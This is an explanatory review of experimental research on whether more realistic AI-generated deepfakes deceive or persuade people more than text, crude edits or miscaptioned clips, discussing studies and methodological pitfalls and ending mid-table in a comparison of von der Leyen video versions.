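# Does greater realism in AI-generated content make it more persuasive or deceptive?

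## What does "more realistic" mean, and which harms could it raise?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound and video from patterns learned in existing material. Since 2017 people have used them to make deepfakes, which are video, audio or images that make a person appear to say or do something they did not. Scholars have warned that deepfakes could sway elections, ruin reputations and undermine video as courtroom evidence. For a long time, research lagged behind these warnings. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases in April 2024 for studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and kept 22 of the 2,004 papers it found.

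Behind most of the warnings lies an assumption that a more convincing fake does more harm. Testing it means first saying what makes a fake more convincing, and an invented case helps. Suppose someone wants voters to believe that a finance minister has privately promised a room of bankers to cut state pensions. She promised nothing of the kind. The falsehood could reach voters in five forms:

- A text post reports the promise in two sentences.
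- A genuine clip shows the minister speaking at a bankers' dinner about something else, under a caption that calls this the moment of the promise.
- A crude edit strings together words from several real interviews, so that she seems to make the promise. The joins are audible.
- A flawed deepfake shows her making the promise in one smooth sentence, but her lips trail the sound and the voice is slightly off.
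- A near-perfect deepfake shows the same scene, and viewers can see and hear nothing wrong with it.

### What differs between the five versions

Realism is how closely a fabricated item resembles a genuine one in look, sound or wording. In the list, only the step from the flawed deepfake to the near-perfect one changes realism alone. Going from the text post to any of the clips changes the modality, which is the form a claim takes (text, audio, image or video). Going from the crude edit to a deepfake changes the tool, and a better tool does not guarantee a better likeness, because a patient editor with ordinary software can produce a closer one than a hasty user of a face-swapping app.

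A crude edit, or cheapfake, is media that someone has altered by cutting, slowing or pasting, without generative AI. The term comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, in which Paris and Donovan traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and concluded that successful deception never required advanced technology. They also counted relabelled footage as a cheap fake. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives a well-known example, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, slowed to make her seem drunk.

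It is better to keep the miscaptioned clip apart, as decontextualised media, because it breaks the link between realism and evidence. 

A miscaptioned video is as realistic as footage can be, because the footage is real and only the caption is false. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) also distinguish miscaptioning from altering or generating footage in *Beyond Credibility*, for which they built miscaptioned, crudely edited and AI-made versions of one false claim. Miscaptioned videos are common. For example, people have passed off footage of other conflicts as Russian attacks on Ukraine.

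Whether people believe a deepfake depends on how plausible its message is, as well as how well the fake is made. For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) hired a visual effects specialist to make three deepfakes of Pelosi from the same real footage. In one, she called for the two parties to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised its opponents. The researchers then asked 601 Americans for their thoughts on the video, without mentioning credibility. Of those who saw the plausible message, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one.

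When explaining their doubts, viewers of the implausible deepfakes said far more often that the video looked artificial (41.8%, against 15.6% for the plausible one), although viewers had rated the videos as similar in quality. Unlikely claims seem to make people look for flaws. Answers to a survey question about how real a video looks will therefore partly reflect how likely its message sounds, so an experiment on realism has to hold the message constant.

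Trust in the source also affects how persuasive content is, separately from its realism. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, that partisans rate misinformation as more accurate when it comes from a politically congenial source. They also expect false claims to do more damage when mainstream outlets repeat them than when fringe sites do. The two-sentence text post might therefore persuade more people under a broadcaster's name than the minister's near-perfect deepfake would on an anonymous account.

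### From exposure to harm

Between a fake and its harm lies a chain of events, and researchers measure different links of it.

| Link | In the minister's case | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen | A voter comes across the item | Views, shares, browsing records |
| Being taken as genuine | The voter thinks the recording is authentic | Credibility ratings, discernment tests |
| Misperception | The voter thinks she made the promise | Questions of fact |
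| Attitude change | The voter likes her less | Ratings of the politician or policy |
| Behaviour | The voter turns against her at the polls | Mostly stated intentions |
| Persistence | Any of this survives for weeks | A second survey after a delay |

Credibility is how accurate, authentic and believable people judge an item to be. Discernment is how well they tell fabricated items from genuine ones, counting both the fakes they believe and the genuine items they reject. Someone who calls every recording fake therefore has no discernment, even though they catch every deepfake.

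A misperception is a false factual belief that a person holds after exposure to an item, whatever they thought of the item. The voter may decide that the clip is fake and still suspect that the minister promised something like it. Conversely, many people who doubted the plausible Pelosi video thought that the recording was real but that she was insincere.

*Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of how misinformation comes to affect behaviour, defines a belief as a judgment of how probable it is that a thing has some property, and an attitude as an evaluation. Two voters could both believe that a candidate promised to cut pensions but have different attitudes toward her. One might not want her in office, while the other, who favours lower pension spending, might like her better for the promise.

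*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) shows how much believing that someone said something can differ from agreeing with it. Across two studies, 7,609 Americans were shown messages from a pool of 72 political advertisements and COVID-19 clips. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or get nothing, so the groups were alike on average beforehand. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, they asked whether Sanders had really said that public college should be free and, separately, whether it should be.

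The results are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 is 2.5 points. Video beat text by 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations on belief that the event had happened, and by 0.08 and 0.11 on attitudes. The videos were not AI fakes, so these results don't establish how deepfakes would perform. They do show that video's advantage over text can be well under half as large for attitudes as for belief.

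Research on misinformation in general finds a similar decline in effects. van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, modest ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions, and that few studies of health misinformation measure real behaviour directly. Effects would shrink in this way if party loyalty, habit and everything else a voter knows about the minister mattered more at each later step. There is even less evidence on whether effects last. Most of the deepfake studies that Ching and colleagues tabulate measured their outcomes straight after exposure. A headline figure for how many viewers a deepfake "fooled" therefore usually covers only one step between exposure and voting, and cannot be used to infer an effect on votes.

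Some harms do not require most of the steps in the chain. A fraudster who imitates a daughter's voice on the phone only needs her father to believe the call is genuine long enough to send money. His attitudes need not change, and the money may still be lost if he discovers the fraud an hour later. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows the images are fake, and a closer likeness may make that harm worse without deceiving anyone. Realistic fakes might also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings.

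### Why people might trust what looks real

The usual theoretical reason for expecting realism to matter is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat resemblance to the world as a sign of truth. It comes from *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on how young people judge digital media. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four kinds of capability that a medium can offer. In the model, a capability supplies a cue that triggers a mental shortcut, which people use to judge credibility, often without noticing.

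Under the heuristic, modality matters because a written report leaves more room for error and deceit than a video. Someone has to put what they saw into words, and the reader has to decode them, whereas video needs little decoding. People should therefore trust audiovisual material more because of its "higher resemblance to the real world". If this is right, voters will accept a video of the minister's promise more readily than the text post.

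Sundar's claim was more qualified than many later citations suggest. The chapter reports that in several studies, college-age participants rated text, or text with pictures, above audio and video. Sundar suggests that they carried over their respect for newspapers, which had a reputation for stricter editing than broadcasters. The chapter also lists mental shortcuts that could make people trust audio and video less, such as the suspicion that flashy presentation hides thin content.

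The heuristic compares video with text, and Weikmann and colleagues point out that it cannot explain why one manipulated video should work better than another. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) partly fills this gap by adding that the prediction should hold for fabricated video only if it has no obvious distortions. On that reading, a near-perfect deepfake benefits fully from looking like the real world, while a flawed one may lose that benefit and give viewers a reason for suspicion that a text post would not. Even so, the heuristic covers only one step, whether people take the content as genuine.

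### How much realism can add

A little arithmetic shows why that link may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Let q be the share of viewers who take the item as genuine, and let their opinion of the minister fall by a points on a 100-point scale. The remaining viewers doubt the item, and their opinion falls by b points. The average effect is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Now replace the crude fake with a polished one that more people accept, and suppose that a and b stay as they were. The average effect grows by

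(change in q) × (a − b).

The marginal effect of realism is the effect of a realistic fake minus the effect of a crude fake carrying the same claim. The result depends on the gap between a and b. In an invented example, greater realism raises the share of people who accept the fake from 30% to 60%, a rise of 30 percentage points, and a is 10.

| Fall among doubters (b) | Crude fake, q = 0.3 | Polished fake, q = 0.6 | Added by realism |
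|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 points | 8.6 | 9.2 | 0.6 |

If people who reject the clip barely react to it, polish adds 2.4 points. If the accusation makes even them think worse of the minister, polish adds only 0.6, although it fools the same number of extra people in both cases. The crude fake in the lower row does more damage than the polished one in the upper row, so a fake can be very harmful even where realism adds almost nothing.

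Holding a and b fixed is a simplification that could make the estimated gain from polish too low or too high. A vivid deepfake might shift believers more than a crude one does. If a rose from 10 to 12 in the upper row, the gain would be 3.6 points instead of 2.4. But people who believe only the polished fake may be harder to move, since they didn't believe the crude one. If they shifted by 4 points instead of 10, the gain would drop to 0.6. The effect on the electorate also depends on how many voters see the clip. If one in fifty does, a gain of 2.4 points among viewers is about 0.05 points across the electorate.

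### Why believers and doubters are the wrong comparison

Comparing people who believed a deepfake with people who doubted it can give misleading estimates of a and b, because participants were randomly assigned to see the deepfake but not to believe it. Suppose a deepfake of a minister has no effect on anyone's opinion of her. People who already despised her will accept it more readily, so believers might rate her at 30 out of 100 and doubters at 55. The comparison then yields an apparent effect of 25 points, even though the whole difference existed before anyone saw the deepfake.

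*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) uses the example of a school that randomly offers a civics class to explain the general problem. To control for political interest, a researcher compares only the students with low interest after the class. But the class has already raised the interest of those who were easiest to reach. The low-interest students left in the treated group are the hardest to interest and disproportionately from poorer homes, so the class may appear to reduce voting even though it didn't.

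The same sorting happens with fakes. People who believe a crude fake are likely to be the most credulous or the most hostile to the minister, while a polished fake also convinces milder sceptics, so comparing the believers of each version is biased too. The bias can be large or small, and in either direction. Asking about attitudes beforehand helps only with the differences the researcher thought to measure. Montgomery and colleagues found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. The same problem can affect mediation analyses, which try to estimate how much of a fake's effect comes through its credibility.

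An experimenter can randomly assign which version people see, then compare the average for everyone who saw one with the average for everyone who saw the other, believers and doubters together. The difference between these averages is the marginal effect of realism, but it does not reveal a or b.

### A crude fake as the baseline

Many experiments instead compare a deepfake with no fake at all, or with a genuine video. When the comparison is with no fake, the effect attributed to the technology includes whatever effect the same accusation would have had in a two-sentence post. The results of Wittenberg and colleagues suggest how large that error can be. Reading a transcript, compared with getting no message, moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, about as much as video added on top of text. Comparing video only with no message would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent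 effect of video.

A finding can also mislead when it lacks a comparison with other formats. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, found that made-up scandals were about as credible in text or audio as in deepfake video. Washington University in St. Louis' summary of the study, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, reports that the deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that the scandals had happened. Without the comparison to text and audio, that figure looks like proof of a new danger. Ching and colleagues complain that many of the experiments they reviewed had no such comparison.

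Comparing a deepfake with text is an imperfect test of realism, because the medium changes too. The closest test compares a polished fake with a crude one that has the same claim, speaker, source and medium. This also matches the choice a propagandist faces, since someone who wanted to smear a minister would seldom give up for lack of AI. They would splice interviews together or write a caption for an old clip. The alternative to a realistic fake is close to no fake at all only when a crude version couldn't work, such as when a caller has to answer questions live in someone else's voice.

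## Do people believe a fabricated video more readily than fabricated text?

The realism heuristic predicts that more voters would accept a deepfake of the finance minister making her promise than a two-sentence post reporting it. But a deepfake also gives people a face and a voice to check, as well as the words. Experiments have found evidence of both effects. People are better at catching fabricated speeches on video than in a transcript, at least when the video has noticeable flaws, and they more readily believe that a genuine event happened when they see it on video. For fabricated events, the results conflict. Video convinced more people than text in some experiments and fewer in two, while several found no difference.

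### Catching a fabricated speech

Groh and colleagues tested discernment in five preregistered experiments (with questions and analyses fixed in advance) on 2,215 recruited participants. Most of the material came from 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were real, and the researchers made the other half by altering the speaker's lips in real footage to match new words.

In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether each speech was real. The researchers randomly varied the format of each speech, from a transcript alone to video with sound. They told participants that half of the speeches were fake, and gave them the right answer after each one. The third experiment, with 1,006 people, was closer to ordinary life. Participants didn't know how many speeches were fake and got no answers until the end. The fakes were also better, because their voices came from a text-to-speech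 program trained on the presidents' voices instead of the actors used in the first experiment. In both experiments, someone guessing at random would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Form of the speech | Correct with actors' voices and feedback | Correct with synthetic voices and no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
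| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

With a transcript, people could judge only by whether the words sounded like something Trump or Biden would say, and they did little better than guessing. Their scores rose when they could see and hear more of the speech. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. Another 41,313 people, who had found the first experiment through search engines or the news, scored 43% on transcripts, which is worse than chance, but over 80% on video with sound.

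Video helped people judge real speeches too, raising accuracy over transcripts by about 12 percentage points in the third experiment, compared with 27 for fabricated speeches. People trusted real speeches more when they could watch them, which fits the realism heuristic, but they also became much more suspicious of fabricated ones, which goes against it.

The type of voice affected how often people caught the deepfakes. In the second experiment, 302 people watched deepfakes of the same speeches with either an actor's voice or a synthetic one. They caught 83% of those with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. But when the researchers compared the two versions of each speech, detection rates differed clearly for only 5 of the 16 speeches.

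Convincing footage can also make a false voice more believable. In the fourth experiment, actors re-recorded 16 real speeches, and 206 people judged whether they were hearing the politician or an actor. They recognised the actors about 85% of the time from audio alone, but about 75% of the time when the actor's voice accompanied the real footage. Groh and colleagues take this drop as a hint of what near-perfect deepfakes might do.

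All these participants knew they were looking for something false. In the fifth experiment, the researchers instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. People voiced suspicion of fabrication for 32% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones, compared with 7% and 5% for transcripts and 13% and 9% for audio. Fakes therefore still stood out most in video. But about two-thirds of the deepfake videos drew no suspicion, although people in the second experiment had caught 72% of deepfakes of this kind when asked directly. The experiment doesn't show how many people were fooled, because those who said nothing about a video's authenticity didn't necessarily believe it.

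People also seem to expect few fakes. In the third experiment, some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others saw 16. Those who saw more fakes were less inclined to call any given speech fake. As a result, they were 5.8 points less accurate on the fabricated speeches and 7.2 points more accurate on the real ones.

### Why older detection scores have dated

An accuracy score measures how well a particular group of people identified a particular set of fakes, so it becomes outdated as fakes improve. Groh and colleagues used lip-syncing on footage of a speaker who was already facing the camera and talking, and enhanced the fakes with methods from 2023.

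Fake still portraits became hard to detect before fake political videos did. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how well people spot generated faces, reviews nine earlier experiments. In many of them, untrained people scored near chance on high-quality faces, including those from StyleGAN2, a generator already in use when Groh and colleagues began their work. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), which tested whether crowds of online workers could screen deepfake videos that include sound, likewise describes accuracy as sometimes close to chance under conditions like those online. It also cites earlier work in which viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

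In a Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed 632 Americans a short video arguing for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. Some saw a genuine recording and others a deepfake. The researchers told participants only afterwards that the video might have been AI-generated, and asked them to judge whether it was. Of those who had seen a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure.

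Only about half of the people who saw a genuine video recognised it as real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). Across both groups, 19.3% of answers were "deepfake". Since the rate was only 16.4% among people who saw a deepfake, it must have been above 19.3% among those who saw a genuine video. Participants were therefore, if anything, slightly more suspicious of the real videos, and showed no discernment.

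In KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026), Banner said detection was "significantly less" than in the team's study two years earlier. Better tools probably explain part of the drop, but the studies had different designs, so it is hard to say how much.

TechBuzz News (2026) reports that the team made the new deepfakes over a weekend, using cheap or open-source software on a student's old laptop. They filmed two researchers reading the same script and then put one's face and voice onto the other. These fakes were harder to detect than a deepfake of a president because most viewers had presumably never seen or heard the speakers before, so they couldn't notice that a voice was slightly off. The script also gave viewers no reason for suspicion, since it was an ordinary opinion on housing.

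Human viewers did better in some recent tests. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people outperformed automated detectors on deepfake videos, and that those with the most experience of AI made the fewest errors. Amacher and colleagues found no such benefit from familiarity with deepfakes. People who called themselves "not at all familiar" with deepfakes judged their video correctly 41.9% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". The findings may differ because knowing about deepfakes, or thinking you do, is different from having spent time with AI output.

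The advantage of video in the experiments of Groh and colleagues should shrink as deepfakes lose their flaws. If the face and voice contain no clues, viewers can only judge whether the speaker would say such a thing, as readers of a transcript do. There is already a sign of this in the table above, where audio's advantage over transcripts fell from 24 points with actors' voices to 7 with synthetic ones, although the lack of feedback may account for some of the drop.

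### Belief and persuasion

Discernment tests don't show whether a fake changes what people think about the world. For genuine recordings, Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's advantage over text was much larger for belief than for attitudes. Across their 72 clips, the largest advantage for attitudes was smaller than the smallest advantage for belief. Video increased people's stated willingness to share the message by 0.08 standard deviations and barely affected their interest in the topic. The results were similar across age groups, parties and levels of political knowledge.

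These figures might be too high or too low for ordinary media use. The text version was a transcript with descriptions of what appeared on screen, and a well-written article might have been more persuasive. But participants had to look at whatever they were given, while on social media a video might catch the attention of someone who would scroll past the same message in text. The clips were also genuine, so the people whom video convinced were right to believe that the events had happened. A fabricated event may be less plausible, and its footage may have flaws.

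In a comparable test with fabrications in the autumn of 2020, Barari and colleagues showed 5,724 Americans a news feed modelled on Facebook, with real stories about candidates in that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some participants' feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to Nieman Lab, a professional Warren impersonator performed several sketches for it in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. The lines imitated her way of speaking and drew on real scandals in which a microphone had caught a Democrat off guard.

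Some participants received the scandal as a deepfake, audio, a text headline or an undisguised comedy skit by the impersonator. Others saw a real attack advertisement against Warren or nothing false. The deepfake deceived 42% of those who saw it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text. Washington University in St. Louis reports that these differences were not statistically significant. The deepfake also did not make people significantly more negative about Warren than the attack advertisement did.

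In the preprint, where the deception rates were slightly different (47% for the deepfake, 48% for audio and 43% for text), 30% of people thought the skit was more likely to be real than not. A large share of those who believed the deepfake would therefore probably have believed the same performance without it. The 17-point gap between the skit and the deepfake is a better measure of the effect of realism than the gap between the deepfake and text, because the performer and the medium stayed the same. However, it doesn't reflect realism alone, since the skit openly presented her as an impersonator.

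The results for attitudes are less conclusive than the main finding suggests. In the preprint, the deepfake lowered Warren's rating by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no scandal, and by 2.9 points compared with the text version. The second difference just missed the usual threshold for significance, and its margin of error ran from roughly no difference to a deepfake penalty of about 6 points, which would be larger than the estimated total effect. The experiment is good evidence that the deepfake did not deceive many more people than the text version did, but it does not settle whether the deepfake lowered Warren's rating more.

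### Experiments that favoured video

The largest advantage for fabricated video comes from a study in India. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) gave rural and urban WhatsApp users three false stories as text, audio or video. Users believed the video versions more readily and were more willing to share them. According to Mimikama's *Fake news as video*, 58% of users believed the stories as video, 48% as audio and 33% as text. Sundar and colleagues attribute the difference to people processing video more superficially.

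*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) exposed 2,085 people to fabricated sex, corruption or prejudice scandals about a politician. The fake videos worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward the politician, while text-only fakes did no substantial damage. This result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Barari and colleagues than the Indian study is, because Dan's content and outcome measures were similar to theirs.

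*Something that They Never Said* (Lee and Shin, 2022) provides less direct evidence than these studies, though it is often grouped with them. In two online experiments, people who saw deepfake news found its source more vivid than people who saw fake news as text, with or without a photograph. Those who found the source more vivid also considered the news more credible and were more willing to engage with it. The effect on vividness is well supported because the researchers assigned the format at random. The link between vividness and credibility is less certain because people who were already inclined to accept the story may have found its source more vivid, which is the sorting problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe. Even if vividness did increase credibility, the deepfake may not have been more credible overall, since flaws in the video could also have made people doubt it.

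### Experiments that found no difference or favoured text

Several experiments support Barari and colleagues' findings. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022) tested a political deepfake and a text version of the same disinformation on 1,244 people in the Netherlands. The deepfake was no more persuasive than the text, and people found it less credible than authentic news on the same topic. The disinformation mainly influenced people who already leaned toward its argument. Similarly, in memory experiments, fabricated clips of nonexistent film remakes produced no more false memories than simple written descriptions did.

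Text had stronger effects than video in two experiments on "resurrection" videos, in which AI makes a dead person speak. For *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie tell their life story or read the same story. Readers were more absorbed by it. The statistical model linked this absorption to higher ratings of the story's credibility and realism, more enjoyment and greater willingness to share. In the other experiment, 332 Americans read or watched first-person accounts by the same scientists in two sessions a week apart. The readers remembered more and thought the accounts were truer, both immediately and a week later.

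This is weak evidence about deception. Einstein died in 1955 and Curie in 1934, so hardly anyone could mistake videos of them addressing a modern audience for real recordings. Viewers were judging a performance, and a talking likeness can distract from a story that would hold a reader's attention. But the result does undermine the assumption that adding a moving face always makes a message more persuasive.

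### Deepfakes against genuine video

*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) used a different design, comparing a deepfake with a genuine recording. The five-second deepfake made a leading Dutch Christian Democrat appear to joke about the crucifixion by saying "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it". In October 2019, 278 people watched either the deepfake or the original clip from a television interview. Those who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the original, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups' attitudes toward his party did not differ significantly.

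The team itself considered the fake poor. The politician's mouth sometimes moved like that of a ventriloquist's dummy, and the voice was "acceptable but not good". Yet only 12 of the 84 people who gave low credibility ratings wrote that someone had probably manipulated the video. Many of the others expressed a general distrust of politicians. Almost three-quarters of those who saw the deepfake had never heard of the technology, which will be true of far fewer viewers today.

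Dobber and colleagues suggest that deepfakes may be more powerful than false news stories, but they didn't test a text version of the joke. The politician's rating might have dropped just as far if people had read that he had told it. They also tested whether the deepfake did more damage when aimed at the people it was most likely to offend, very religious Christians who had voted for his party. The effect looked stronger among them, but this comparison was based on 24 people. Christians as a whole reacted less than non-religious participants did.

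The Utah team (Amacher and colleagues) also measured persuasion by asking people how they would vote on the housing measure before and after watching the video. They found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between deepfakes and genuine recordings, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media".

This conclusion has several problems. The team measured opinion change as the absolute difference between the two answers, so a shift away from the video's position counted as much as a shift toward it, and random changes counted too. There was also no group that watched nothing, so both kinds of video may have persuaded hardly anyone. And finding no difference doesn't prove that the two effects are equal.

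Even if the effects were equal, that would not be very surprising, because the genuine and fake speakers gave the same arguments for or against the measure, and neither was a public figure whose endorsement might count for something. If viewers were persuaded by the arguments, it should make little difference who appeared to deliver them. The minister's case is different because the news there is that *she* said it. The Utah study is therefore better evidence of how hard current deepfakes are to detect than of how much harm they do.

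### Why the results conflict

The experiments that compared video with text differ in more than their results:

| Experiment | Items | Text version | Main outcome | Did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | 32 speeches, half fabricated | Transcript | Telling real from fake | Video |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 72 genuine clips | Transcript with descriptions | Belief and attitudes | Video, mostly on belief |
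| Barari and colleagues | Invented scandals about one senator | Headline | Belief and attitudes | No clear difference |
| Sundar and colleagues | Three false stories | Text-only story | Belief and sharing | Video |
| *Resurrecting Historical Figures* | Two scientists' life stories | First-person narrative | Absorption in the story | Text |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measure different outcomes. Some measure how well people detect fakes, while others measure how much people believe what they see, so a higher score on a fabricated item can mean opposite things. In the experiments of Groh and colleagues, video helped people detect fakes, which is the opposite of what a propagandist would want. Absorption in a story is a third outcome, and it doesn't require belief, since people can be absorbed by something they know is fiction.

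The 25-point advantage for video over text that Sundar and colleagues found could also partly reflect which three stories they chose. If the advantage varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over three stories has a standard error of 15/√3, or about 9 points, from the choice of stories alone. Recruiting more participants would not reduce this error, but using 72 stories would bring it below 2 points. Fakes do seem to vary a lot. In the third experiment of Groh and colleagues, people did significantly better with video than with a transcript on 21 of the 32 speeches, but showed no clear gain on the other 11.

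Plausibility is probably one of the main reasons people believe some items more than others. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% correctly identified a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. That difference is far larger than any gap between video and text in these studies. The clips also differed in quality and setting, so plausibility may not explain all of it. But Hameleers and colleagues found a large effect of plausibility among three Pelosi deepfakes that they built from the same footage.

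Whether video or text is more convincing could also depend on how plausible the claim is. People have no reason to examine a video closely if they find its claim believable, so they may take the footage as proof. When the claim is outlandish, they look for flaws, and a video gives them more to check than a headline does.

Whether viewers find flaws in a deepfake depends on its quality. In their review of earlier work, Weikmann and colleagues note that people often rate authentic videos as more credible than deepfakes, but this difference disappeared in experiments with high-quality deepfakes. The Dutch crucifixion joke shows that a clumsy fake can also go unnoticed when viewers have no reason to suspect one. Flaws seem to make a deepfake less credible only when something prompts people to look for them, such as an odd message, a warning or an experimenter's question.

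None of this fully explains why Dan found damage from video but not from text, while Barari and colleagues found roughly equal deception. One possible reason is that many Americans already had firm views of Warren in 2020, and a video may do more to shape opinion of a politician people know little about. No experiment here varied how well known the politician was, so this is a guess.

### What a comparison with text reveals about realism

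If a deepfake and a headline deceive equally many people, it may seem to follow that making deepfakes more realistic would be pointless. It doesn't. Let T be the share of people who believe the text, V the share who believe the deepfake, and V* the share who would believe a flawless version of it. Then

V − T = (V* − T) − (V* − V).

The experiments measure the left side. The first bracket on the right is what a flawless video would add to text, and the second is what the deepfake loses through its flaws. Barari and colleagues found V and T to be about 42% each, so the two brackets must be about equal. Both could be zero, in which case a better deepfake would deceive no more people. They could also both be 20 points, in which case a flawless version would have deceived about 62%.

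An advantage for video over text is just as ambiguous. In Dan's experiment, fake videos did damage that text did not, but it made no difference whether the videos were crude edits or deepfakes. Video adds a face, a voice and a sense of presence, and a crude fake can supply all of these.

The voice comparison by Groh and colleagues is more direct evidence, because the voice changed while the medium and the speeches stayed the same. People missed 17% of the deepfakes voiced by actors and 28% of those with synthetic voices. Greater realism therefore led people to mistake more fakes for genuine videos, though the experiment did not measure what they then thought of the speaker.

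The Utah results suggest that viewers can no longer tell some deepfakes from real recordings. Those deepfakes should be about as believable as genuine video, so studies of genuine video give a reasonable first estimate of their advantage over text. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had a larger effect than text by about a quarter of a standard deviation on belief that the event happened, and by about a tenth on attitudes. The estimate could be well off for a smear. Most people had little reason to doubt that Bernie Sanders wanted free public college, whereas a video of the minister promising bankers a pension cut would have to overcome whatever voters already believed about her.

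## Does a polished fake change beliefs more than a crude one?

Only a few experiments have compared a polished fake with a crude one in the same medium. They suggest that a polished fake is harder to spot, but that a crude one can create most of the same false beliefs. No one has shown that a polished fake changes attitudes more than a crude one. But most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage for the polished fake, and several changed the message along with the quality.

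### Polish and credibility

The largest test of deepfake quality, reported by Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026) in *The Psychology of Deception*, involved 1,124 people in the United Kingdom, Italy and Slovenia. Participants watched two videos of about a minute each, one on climate change and one on immigration, in which well-known public figures argued for or against action. Some people saw real recordings, some saw high-quality deepfakes and some saw low-quality ones. Between 43.5% and 60.4% of viewers recognised the low-quality deepfakes as fake, compared with 30.9% to 36.6% for the high-quality ones.

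Technical polish may explain only part of that gap. To make the low-quality deepfakes, the team worsened the voice, lip movements and picture, but also changed the supposed source and gave the speakers messages that clashed with their known views. In the Pelosi experiment, an implausible message was enough to make many viewers call a deepfake artificial, even though its technical quality was the same.

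Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, kept the script fixed. In the last of their three experiments, 365 Americans watched a seven-minute lesson about viruses. One group saw the original recording of an actor. The other groups saw versions with a synthetic face, voice or both.

Viewers gave the original an average credibility rating of 6.18 out of 7, and the version with a synthetic face and voice 5.64, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not lower credibility significantly. When asked whether someone had digitally altered the video, 54% of those who saw the fully synthetic version said yes, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

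A flawless deepfake would look and sound like a genuine recording, so this drop roughly estimates how much credibility a deepfake loses through its flaws. The estimate may not apply to a political smear, because the lesson was true and uncontroversial. That probably explains why even the flawed version scored far above the middle of the scale. The team also made the deepfakes with 2023 software, which animated a small portrait that they then pasted back into the video.

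Some of the drop in credibility may have little to do with AI. In their first experiment, Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over the genuine video. They chose this ghosting effect because it did not look like deliberate deception. Credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8, nearly as much as it did with the deepfake, although most viewers of the ghosted version also suspected digital alteration. In the second experiment, neither a milder ghosting effect nor a one-second lag between picture and sound made the video significantly less credible than the original. Viewers seem to tolerate some obvious technical faults when they have no reason to distrust the speaker.

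More advanced tools do not always produce a more credible fake. Weikmann and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2023 by showing 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The starting point was a real interview in which she spoke about the importance of Christian values in Europe. One group saw it with an accurate caption. The other three saw a caption claiming that she "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome, with one of these videos:

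- The miscaptioned version used the interview unchanged.
- The cheapfake added her own words from other interviews, in which she said that Christian refugees were welcome.
- The deepfake used a professional voice imitator and an app that matched her lips to the new words. In it, she said that Ukrainian refugees of this religion were "particularly welcome".

The researchers measured three outcomes on seven-point scales:

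| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Miscaptioned | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

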